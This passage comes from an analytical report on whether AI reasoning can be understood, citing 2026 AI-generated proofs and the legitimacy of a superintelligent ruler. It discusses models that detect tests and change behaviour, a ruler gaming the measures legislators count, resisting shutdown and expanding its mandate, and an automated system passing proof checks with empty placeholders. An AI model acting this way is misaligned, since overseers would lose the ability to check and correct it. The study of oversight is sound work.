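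This is a good argument against a total gap between minds, but any gap between us and an AI trained on human writing would be partial at most. The AI could talk sensibly about money, pain and wheelchairs and still use a few concepts that it could not convey to us. Davidson thought partial gaps made little sense either, because a listener can never cleanly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Thomas Nagel answered him in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds stop developing at the age of nine. They could talk to ordinary adults about many things, and a philosopher among them might conclude that whatever they could not understand made no sense. He would be wrong, and Nagel thought adults might be making the same mistake about minds better than theirs.

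Machines also provide evidence of thought other than their words. If a chess program keeps winning with moves that no expert can explain, there is presumably something to understand, even if nobody can translate it. But winning alone does not show what it is, since the program might have a concept that people lack or might only have calculated further ahead.

### Universal explainers and a million clerks

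The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. Much of his case rests on computation, and that part runs roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program.
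3. Whatever happens in a superior mind when it understands something is a computation.
4. Such a mind therefore differs from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by building machines.

If a large model performs a trillion operations for each word, a person doing one operation a second would need about 31,700 years to produce a single word. A million clerks who divided the work perfectly and never slept would need just under 12 days.

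Whether a task is possible in principle can therefore matter much less than how long it takes. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers are wrong to treat efficiency as a practical detail. Adding clerks does not always help much. If the work doubles with each added item, a thousand times as many clerks can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

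A bigger difficulty is that none of the clerks would know why the model had chosen the word. John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Some critics reply that the whole system, including the man and his rule book, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, that does not help Deutsch, whose claim requires the person to understand.

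The same thing can happen to an expert reading a proof. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser asked him to read a difficult handwritten manuscript. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow writes, "I had nothing." He really understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

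Deutsch thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticizing them, not merely by carrying out steps. He also thinks this process has no built-in limit, but his argument from computers doesn't establish that. A computer can run any program because someone can load any program into it. A person has to learn a new way of thinking, and whether people can learn every concept is what McGinn and Deutsch disagree about.

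### Help from notebooks and colleagues

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accept that people may never find some answers intuitive. McGinn wrote that the link between brain and consciousness strikes people as "eerie, even faintly comic", and they think he may be right that it always will. But they argue that this doesn't mean people could never find the correct theory and write it down. Physicists use quantum mechanics every day and make extremely accurate predictions with it, though they can't picture what it describes. In a later article with Taner Edis, Vlerick and Boudry added that we can infer little from the limits of an unaided brain about what people can do with writing, mathematics, instruments and colleagues.

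This is persuasive if understanding a theory means being able to state and use it, but less so if it means seeing why the theory is true. The applicant needs something closer to the second kind, because she wants to judge whether the agency had a good reason. Institutions also extend understanding only under certain conditions. In Hardwig's example of a physics collaboration with 99 authors, no one understood the whole experiment, but somebody understood each part. If an institution includes a machine whose reasoning nobody follows, nobody understands that part, and hiring more people would not help unless one of them could learn to follow the machine.

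### Teaching grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. The researchers used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself instead of studying human games. Its neural network produces a long list of numbers for each chess position, and the researchers treated a concept as a weighted combination of those numbers. One way they searched for concepts was to look for combinations that reliably distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse lines it had considered.

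Most of the candidate concepts would not have helped a grandmaster, so the researchers kept only those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong humans, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. For each of these, they collected positions in which it mattered a great deal. Four top grandmasters tried some of the positions and then studied AlphaZero's moves in them. All four improved when they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

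Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but they tested only concepts that another learner had already picked up from examples. The candidates this filter discarded may have been noise, or they may have included concepts that people could not learn.

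The grandmasters learned from examples of something nobody had put into words, much as a trainee learns to read scans beside an experienced radiologist. They could find the right move more often but could not necessarily say what the concept was. This shows that the concepts were not beyond their understanding, but a letter to a refused applicant would have to put the reasons into words.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

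Mathematics is a clearer test than chess because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. If people cannot understand a proof that has passed this check, they know the reasoning is not at fault.

Philosophers have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof because it was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could personally check all of it. He thought that those who accepted the four-color theorem were relying on something like an experiment with a machine, and so had changed what they meant by "proof".

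Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only how people find out that something is a proof, and that computers give them another way. He seems right about correctness, but De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians also want other things from a proof. Anyone with enough training can, in principle, check an ordinary proof without trusting anybody else, and its ideas can spread to other work.

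A proof can be unsurveyable without involving closure. Any student could check one of Appel and Haken's cases by hand, and the only obstacle to checking them all is that there are so many and each takes so long. The proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 raise a harder question, because some of them seemed strange as well as long.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimization problems, beating one standard approximation method even slightly is as hard as finding the best answer. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost all of the new proofs were apparently not yet understood by any human. He quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward a proof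 of the conjecture. She said OpenAI's paper read as if someone on psychedelics had written it, and that it introduced "a completely new bizarre code".

In this field, a code records a value with so much repetition that a checker can catch errors by reading just a few entries. The familiar "long code" records one of ten possible values by listing the answer to every yes-or-no question about it, which takes 2^10, or 1,024, entries. Moshkovitz wrote that the new code was "some alien craziness" rather than the long code or its shorter relative, and that it was a recursive construction with its own test for errors.

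Moshkovitz's account does not seem to describe closure, because on the first evening she had already worked out what the new object was for and which known objects it differed from. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to state precisely what one part of the construction achieved, and it did so by combining claims scattered throughout the paper. Much of her complaint was about bad writing. Less than two weeks later, Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reported that Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version and received one. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists working on related mathematics rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

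People simplified other results from the same weeks almost at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n. In late October, OpenAI released an algorithm whose exponent grows a little more slowly, roughly as n log log n/√(log n), which refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), written that same week, recommends an easier version by the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell and mentions another by Shiva Kintali. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm.

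The explanations kept getting shorter. A month after the announcement, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that needs no outside results. By then Siggy, a blogger with a physics doctorate, had outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) for readers who had first met the hypothesis in a post about puzzles. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, but they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem. This does not weaken the evidence against closure, because a concept learned from a machine is still one that a human can learn.

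*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The proof concerns two problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow with the square of the list's length for the first problem and the cube of the number of points for the second. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The proof works by finding triangles in certain networks, and the paper cites work on that subject from 1997. Similarly, after an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in May, human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

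### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is a harder case because no one yet understands it as a whole. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge did not publish a full version in ordinary mathematical language, whose length he put at about 60,000 pages.

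The mathematician Maksym Radziwill complained in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the aim of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Kevin Buzzard said much the same, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026): "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Within a week, researchers at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6 percent according to miho's Czech news item *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take more than 23 working years, while reading the short version would take a little over five weeks. Someone who read the short version might still follow every step without seeing the point, as Fortnow did in 1985. But the proof plainly did not need its original length.

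The ideas may not be entirely foreign either. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised decades ago for a related problem. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who warns that he is not a mathematician, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which it won by searching through far more moves than any human could. If he is right, people lack time and a good guide, not a concept. It is too early to be sure, because a new concept could be hidden in the lines that nobody has understood yet.

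### Why mathematics is an easy case

Experts soon restated the reasoning in these proofs, or at least large parts of it, in terms they already had. The new code in the Unique Games proof is the nearest thing to an alien concept, and Moshkovitz could describe it within hours. This is what we would expect if people can learn the unfamiliar ideas. If closure were common wherever machines outdo people, some experts should by now have met an idea that no one could explain, and none has reported one. But a few weeks is a short time, and closure is probably least likely to occur in mathematics.

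Humans posed all these problems using concepts they already had, and the systems that solved them learned from human mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls this training data the output of "canonicalization", the slow process in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural form and connect it to others. A system trained this way is likely to produce arguments that mathematicians can absorb, but a machine that learned from its own experience and chose its own questions might not.

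A proof also has to break down into small steps that follow from one another by fixed rules, so a person can check any step even if she cannot see where the proof is going. A judgment that a claimant is exaggerating may not break down into such steps, and if it rests on a concept that people lack, they may have no smaller part of it to check.

Mathematicians can also replace a proof they don't understand. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the proof, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a famous result in his field, but Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, Stanford's Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript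 by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that proposes a proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, people may learn why the hypothesis is true without ever understanding Claude's proof.

For a mathematician this is nearly as good, because any valid proof establishes the theorem. It helps the applicant less. If engineers found a clear argument for refusing her that the model had not used, it might show that the refusal was correct, but she still would not know why the model had refused her or whether it would treat the next applicant by the same reasoning. The quick human versions of the AI proofs are therefore good evidence that people can understand machines' results, but weaker evidence that they can understand how the machines reached them.

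An agency could use closure as an excuse, much as offices use "nobody here knows", by telling the applicant that its model's reasoning is beyond human understanding. No engineer is in a position to know that. An engineer could honestly say only that nobody has understood the reasoning yet, and she should be able to add who has tried, for how long and with what tools.

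## Would a superintelligent ruler's opacity be a new kind or a larger degree?

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let superintelligent systems make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted people to "have the agency over the future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions but should keep making many others themselves, even if AI would decide better. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering free will.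 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

According to Mills, people who favor handing over some decisions compare them to driving. They argue that once the figures show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. The argument doesn't require passengers to understand the car, because they can count crashes, much as doctors can count the patients who do better on lithium.

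A government's success is harder to measure. Suppose a country lets a superintelligence run its disability allowance. The system raises the eligibility threshold from 40 points to 45 and predicts that disabled people as a whole will be better off in ten years. A woman who scores 42 loses her allowance. She cannot follow the system's reasoning, and neither can her lawyer, the ministry's economists or the engineers who built it.

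### What would make it a new kind

Her situation would be new if it called for a new remedy. Disclosure, teaching, rewriting, better records and better tools can each remove some familiar kind of opacity. If none of them could help anyone understand the new threshold, its opacity would differ in kind from that of a secret formula or a badly written letter.

A superintelligent ruler's opacity would also be new in kind if citizens had lost every check that makes familiar opacity bearable. Most citizens can't follow the Federal Reserve's economists, but other economists can, voters can see the inflation rate, and a president can eventually appoint someone else.

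People may be able to check a decision even if no remedy can remove its opacity, much as trials can test lithium although nobody can yet explain how it works. Conversely, disclosure would remove the opacity of secret police files, but the people in them have no check if the police answer to nobody. Losing checks matters more to the woman who scored 42 than losing remedies for opacity, because she can live with a decision that nobody understands if somebody can catch its mistakes.

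### A ladder with no obvious break

The argument for a difference of degree is that opacity can increase in small steps. Most people cannot check their accountant's reading of the tax code. They are less able to follow a central banker, and less able still to follow a brilliant mathematician. A machine slightly cleverer than the mathematician would be one more step, and a machine slightly cleverer than that another. People who already trust experts they cannot follow don't seem to gain a new reason to stop trusting at any particular step.

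Danaher considers a similar reply to his worries about algorithms, that citizens already depend on experts to package difficult ideas and decide on their behalf. He agrees, but calls this a compromise that people should probably overcome if they can. He adds that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and citizens until the compromise no longer works. This last point is the better answer to the ladder argument, because a gradual change can still cross a threshold. Disliking deference doesn't answer the argument, since a machine might only add more of what people already dislike.

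The ladder looks smooth because it measures how far each expert is from the citizen. Counting the people who could check the expert for her gives a different picture. These are rough guesses for a large country:

| Whose reasoning | People who could check it |
|---|---|
| An accountant | Hundreds of thousands |
| A central banker | Thousands |
| A genius at the edge of a field | A dozen |
| A superintelligence | Perhaps nobody |

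Help is harder for her to find when the number of people who could give it falls from thousands to a dozen, and impossible to find when it falls to zero. The genius is also human, and his hidden tendencies are probably much like other people's. Hill thinks this similarity is what makes human opacity tolerable.

A defender of the ladder can reply that the number need not reach zero. Mathematicians restated much of the reasoning in the AI proofs of autumn 2026 within weeks, so perhaps a superintelligence would only make its checkers slower. But delay has a threshold too. Suppose a review team needs ten days to understand each decision, or about three decisions a month. The team keeps up if the machine makes two a month, but if it makes four, the team is 12 decisions behind after a year and 120 behind after ten, when a new decision would wait more than three years for review. The machine could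 go from two decisions a month to four without any change in its mind. A legislature could deal with the backlog by limiting decisions, hiring more teams or having them review a random sample, so by the remedy test the backlog would not be a new kind of opacity.

A country could also cross a threshold without anyone choosing to, through a series of democratic votes, none of which would hand over power by itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways in which a superintelligence with a limited mandate could come to govern more and more. Legislators who see it do well in one field may vote to give it another. In an emergency it may act beyond its mandate, and if it succeeds, they will probably approve afterward. Fields of policy also overlap, so someone can always argue that it cannot run disability benefits properly without a say in taxes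 and housing.

### Minds that are roughly equal

Tony Rost makes the most developed case that a superintelligent ruler's opacity would be of a new kind. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those who are governed. John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens have to be able to follow the reasons. Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination, which is an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives, even if it is never used. Citizens can control such a power only if they can tell when someone is abusing it. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On his view they need not understand its reasoning, but they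 have to be able to judge its record.

Rost tests these requirements on a fairly favorable case. His imagined superintelligence governs only a limited field, people can override it and must periodically renew its mandate, and it at least tries to do its job. He still finds that it would fail four of his six requirements for legitimate authority.

Rost uses "opacity" more narrowly than this report does, for reasoning that people cannot reach because they lack the right tools. He calls reasoning that they could not follow even with full access "incomprehensible". In the remedy test, the answer for the first is "better tools" and for the second "nothing". A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a determined reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Teaching would not close a much larger gap between minds. Danaher considers drugs or implants that would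 make everyone as clever as the cleverest people, and concludes that they might let citizens match human experts but not the algorithms.

Rost expects incomprehensible reasoning to be normal for a superintelligent ruler. He argues that its advantage would come from thinking in ways people cannot, and that it would lose this advantage if it had to reason only in ways people can follow. This does not quite follow, because a policy can be found by one method and justified by another. A safecracker may find the combination by a method nobody else understands, but anyone can see whether the door opens. A law could let the machine search for policies by any method, but let the government adopt only those it could justify in terms people can check. The country would lose only the good policies that have no such justification. Rost accepts that his classification is debatable. He writes that if better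 tools turn out to be enough, this failure becomes a technical problem and no longer calls for a new political theory.

Rost's argument about accountability holds even if the incomprehensibility is temporary. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, he divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an institution does and why, the institution has to justify itself to somebody, and somebody can punish it or replace its leaders. In a central bank, one part can fail without the others. While the Federal Reserve was hiding its directive, its chair still had to answer to Congress, and presidents could choose his successor.

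Three checks are better than one only if they don't always fail together. Suppose each misses one bad decision in five. If they fail independently, a bad decision gets past all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail together, it gets past them 20 percent of the time, the same as with one check.

Rost thinks all three would fail together for a superintelligence, because they depend on overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. Legislators who cannot follow its reasoning cannot evaluate its testimony or be sure that a penalty would work on something so much cleverer than they are.

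Part of this argument is true by definition. Rost calls the gap between ruler and overseers "radical" when the overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough to keep such checks working, so the checks necessarily fail under a radical gap. The claims that need support are that a superintelligence would open such a gap and that the checks would then fail at about the same time. Rost also answers a related charge, that he took his requirements from democratic theory and applied them to something that could never meet them. He shows that the same requirements produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. This is a good defense of the requirements, but it is not evidence about a superintelligence.

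Rost's other 2026 paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works inside, which is a reason to doubt that everything would fail at once. People could therefore keep the power to dismiss a superintelligence after they stopped understanding it, provided that it could not resist. Rost considers preventing resistance an unsolved technical problem. Legislators would also need a reason to use the power, but visible results might supply one. If evictions of disabled people doubled in the year after the threshold rose, legislators could act without understanding why.

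Against this, Rost argues that a sufficiently capable ruler could foresee and shape the measures by which people judge it. If the legislature counted evictions, for example, the ruler could pay the rent of anyone about to be evicted and cut something nobody counted, such as home visits. Human officials also manipulate measures, but a school inspector can guess how teachers might coach pupils for a test because she could have thought of it herself. Legislators could not anticipate a superintelligence's methods in this way, which is probably the best reason to think that its opacity would be worse in kind.

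### Six types and a boundary

Rost also looked for early signs of this change in the ways people govern AI today. He sorts what he found into six types of opacity, in order of how far the AI systems outdo their overseers:

| Type | His example | What disclosure does |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The secret formula behind COMPAS | Restores oversight |
| Complexity | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Helps in part, since staff can study any one device closely but not all of them |
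| Regulatory | EU committees that turn words like "fairness" into technical standards | Helps in part, by letting the public see and dispute the choices |
| Epistemic | Proposals to inspect AI as inspectors check nuclear sites | Fails, because inspectors can count centrifuges but cannot prove that a model lacks an ability |
| Adversarial | A model that recognizes a test and changes its behavior | Fails, because the model adapts to it |
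| Self-referential | AI companies that write, run and interpret their own safety rules | Fails, because nobody outside is in charge |

Rost's "epistemic" type concerns whether an area has any reliable way of verifying things, while Humphreys's epistemic opacity concerns whether someone knows the steps of a calculation.

He draws a boundary between the epistemic and adversarial types. In the types above it, opacity comes from how information or institutions are arranged, so rearranging them changes what overseers can see. In the types below it, the party that is supposed to be overseen either reacts to disclosure or controls it. But if this boundary marks a new kind of opacity, people crossed it long before machines did. The Federal Reserve's committee probably did so when it stopped keeping detailed minutes in 1976.

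Simple machines can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Researchers had noticed odd results when measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The software was far simpler than a modern AI model, and engineers who had the code could have found the trick in it. Adapting to a test therefore defeats disclosure only if people also can't understand the system that is disclosed.

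Rost similarly expects that a powerful but passive system, such as a climate model, would remain governable through disclosure, while a weaker system that responds strategically would resist it. The Volkswagen case only partly fits the second prediction, because the software defeated the test but would not have hindered someone reading its code. The case also suggests that the types of opacity need not appear in order of capability.

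Self-referential opacity does not depend on a system's intelligence. A company that assesses itself is equally unaccountable whatever it makes, and a law appointing an outside inspector would change that. Of the six types, then, only adversarial opacity is a good candidate for a new kind, and only in a system whose workings nobody can read.

Rost offers his findings as hypotheses, with serious caveats. He compared six arrangements against six requirements and gave all 36 ratings himself. Sentencing tools were strained or failing on three requirements, medical devices on one, the EU's AI Act on three, the UK's AI Security Institute on four, and the companies' voluntary promises on all six. He left nuclear inspection out of this count because it is only an analogy. The strain seems to grow with the capability of the AI, but the companies' promises are also the weakest institution in the sample,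 and without them the pattern nearly disappears. The medical regulator oversees more sophisticated systems than the courts do but does better, probably because it can order recalls and has a century of practice. Rost concedes that ranking the arrangements by maturity would fit the results about as well. Recent models also often detect signs of being tested, which weakens any evidence from their behavior in tests.

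### Rival machines as go-betweens

Laypeople can reasonably trust experts partly because rival experts can follow their reasoning and benefit from exposing their mistakes. Rost argues that people lack this reason to trust the most capable AI. Goldman's advice on choosing between experts depends on having other experts to consult and a track record to check, but a system that outperforms everyone has no human peers, and its record comes largely from tests it may learn to game.

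Some of the people who catch mistakes work inside the government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes human institutions as places where officials with different views "fight things out", and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. The resistance often fails. Robodebt went ahead despite government lawyers' doubts, but a public inquiry later found their advice. If a single system did the work of the lawyers, the economists and the minister, there might be no record of disagreement for an inquiry to find.

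Other AI systems might take over this role. If the parliamentary opposition, the courts and a disability charity each had a superintelligence from a different company, those systems could look for flaws in the ruler's reasoning when it raised the threshold to 45. Rost says his analysis assumes a single system, and that several systems checking each other might solve some of the problems he found.

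Such rivals would be useful, but they would not fully replace human ones. If their makers trained them on much the same text, they might share mistakes, as the surgeons who favored radical mastectomy did. If they disagreed in terms no person could follow, the legislature would be in the position of the judge in Merrill's case, but with less hope of learning enough to choose. If they agreed, nobody could easily tell whether they were right, shared an error or were cooperating because it suited them.

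Danaher raised three further problems in 2016, when he considered giving every citizen a private AI assistant to explain the algorithms that affect her. Companies and governments have the largest datasets, so their systems would be better informed than hers. Most people could not build an assistant and would have to trust whoever did. They might also defer to the assistant instead of understanding the algorithms. Danaher's example is chess teams of a person and a computer, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

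Another suggestion is a chain of machines, in which people check a system slightly cleverer than they are, that system checks a slightly cleverer one, and so on up to the ruler. Each check might work fairly well because the gap in ability is small, but errors accumulate. If each of ten links passes on a correct verdict 95 percent of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). With ten links at 99 percent, it would be right about 90 percent of the time, so a chain could work if each link were very reliable.

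A rival machine is most useful when people can check its claims without trusting it. Suppose the charity's system reports that the ruler's forecast counts people who died as having left the allowance for a job, and identifies the column where this happens. A clerk can check that column the same afternoon without knowing how the system found the mistake or whether it has motives of its own. But she can't check an objection this way if it rests on a concept that no person has.

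### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians accept the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis much as the clerk accepts the objection, because a computer has checked it. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, proposes the same kind of checking in government when an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences. The claims on which a decision depends would come in a form that a computer can check, with a proof or certificate attached, so officials would not have to rely on how persuasive the system sounds.

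The approach would suit some public decisions very well. Suppose a superintelligence matched Italy's teachers to schools by a method nobody could follow. The education ministry could publish the lowest score that won a place at each school, and each teacher could check whether her own score was higher than that at any school she preferred to the one she got. If 100,000 teachers each listed 20 schools, a computer could check them all in seconds, with at most two million comparisons. Real rules would also have to allow for subjects and special cases. The teachers could fully check whether the ministry had respected their scores without understanding the matching.

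The new threshold for the disability allowance is a harder case. If 20,000 people score between 40 and 44 and each receives 10,000 dollars a year, raising the threshold to 45 saves 200 million dollars a year, and anyone with the records can check that. Suppose the ruler also proves that spending the money on rehabilitation will leave disabled people better off if it gets as many of them back to work as the ruler assumes. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the assumption is true, because the assumption is about people and employers.

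Park accepts that a valid proof may rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly worded question. He also describes how a computer can approve a proof that shows nothing. After an OpenAI model disproved the 1946 conjecture about distances between points, a research team set an automated system to translate the argument into Lean. Lean's library lacked the number theory it needed, so the system used placeholders that passed the checker's tests but proved nothing. Another team finished the translation only by listing two deep results as unproved assumptions. People who knew the mathematics could spot both problems. A ministry where nobody could read the formal statement might not notice that its proof was about something else.

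How much people can check without following the reasoning therefore depends on the question:

| Decision | What people could check | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Matching teachers to schools | Whether anyone lost a place to a lower-scoring colleague | Whether the scores reward good teaching |
| Approving a drug | Results of a randomized trial | Harms too rare or too slow for the trial to show |
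| Raising the threshold to 45 | Who loses the allowance and how much it saves | Whether disabled people will be better off in ten years |
| Setting an interest rate | Inflation and employment afterward | What a different rate would have done |
| Spending on disabled people instead of schools | Whether the sums add up | Whether it is the right choice |

Driving belongs near the top of this table, because crashes are easy to count and soon happen if a car is badly designed. The comparison with self-driving cars therefore supports handing over some decisions but not others. In his reply to Axios, Amodei also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving.

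Governments can sometimes move a decision up the table by running an experiment. They could raise the threshold in a few randomly chosen districts and compare them with the others after two years, which would test the assumption about rehabilitation. They cannot do this with a treaty or a war. Nor can an experiment show how much a country owes disabled people compared with schoolchildren. But people understand that question and have always argued about it, so they have less reason to leave it to a ruler whose reasoning they cannot follow.

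Where a decision's results arrive soon and can be compared with something, a superintelligence's opacity would be no worse than that of lithium, a drug whose effects have been tested although its mechanism is not fully understood. It would look like a new kind of opacity where nobody can follow the reasoning, no rival system can reduce its objections to something a person can check, and the results arrive too late or cannot be compared with anything. Human rulers also make decisions whose results come late or cannot be compared, including most decisions to go to war, but other people can at least argue with their reasons beforehand.

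### Whether opacity makes a government illegitimate

Even if people could check a great many of its decisions, they might still ask whether such a ruler had the right to make them. Danaher argues that opacity itself is a threat to that right. He models his argument on a worry of the philosopher David Estlund, that people who judge governments only by results may have to accept rule by those who know best. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the wise:

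1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Relying more on algocratic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. Relying on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher's example of how this happens is Amazon, which in some warehouses stores each item wherever a shelf has room. Very different products sit side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route that an algorithm plans. They know the system exists to save space and time, but nobody could keep track of it unaided. Danaher worries that a series of improvements that each look sensible could make public decisions similarly hard to follow.

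Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. The state can use force, and treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every detail. The woman who scored 42 would therefore be entitled to more than a letter saying that the new threshold is good for disabled people. But Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He thinks both results and procedures matter to legitimacy, so a loss of understanding has to be weighed against gains such as catching more tax evasion.

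Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher oversimplifies. On his account, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the government owes the public and of the public's rights. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. The standards people apply to human governments therefore have less force against them, and a case that rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a different argument.

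Opacity alone does not seem to make a decision illegitimate. Juries in England and the United States usually give no reasons for their verdicts, yet few people consider the verdicts illegitimate. Defendants have other protections, such as a public trial, a say in who sits on the jury in many courts, and a right to appeal if the judge misdirects the jury. People would have much more reason to object if a secret panel convicted them without a hearing, and they would be objecting to the lack of a hearing as much as the lack of reasons.

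The claim about duties is less persuasive while people remain in charge. An agency that adopts a model's score as its own decision still owes the applicant a fair hearing, whether or not the model owes her anything. The claim is stronger if a superintelligence rules and no minister adopts its decisions. In that case, people can hold the machine to the usual standards if it can have duties. Otherwise, the blame falls on those who gave it power without making anyone accountable for its use.

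Some objections to a superintelligent ruler do not depend on opacity, and would still apply if it explained everything clearly enough for anyone to understand. Rost cites Estlund's point that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule, and Pettit would call even a benevolent ruler a source of domination if nobody could control it.

Volkov's account focuses on the rights that opacity would damage, and for the woman who lost her allowance the obvious one is the right to appeal. A court whose judges could not follow the ruler's reasoning could still check her file, the arithmetic and whether the ruler had kept within its mandate. The judge in Merrill's case did little more than that when he left the economics to the Federal Reserve, but outside economists such as Milton Friedman could argue with the Federal Reserve's committee.
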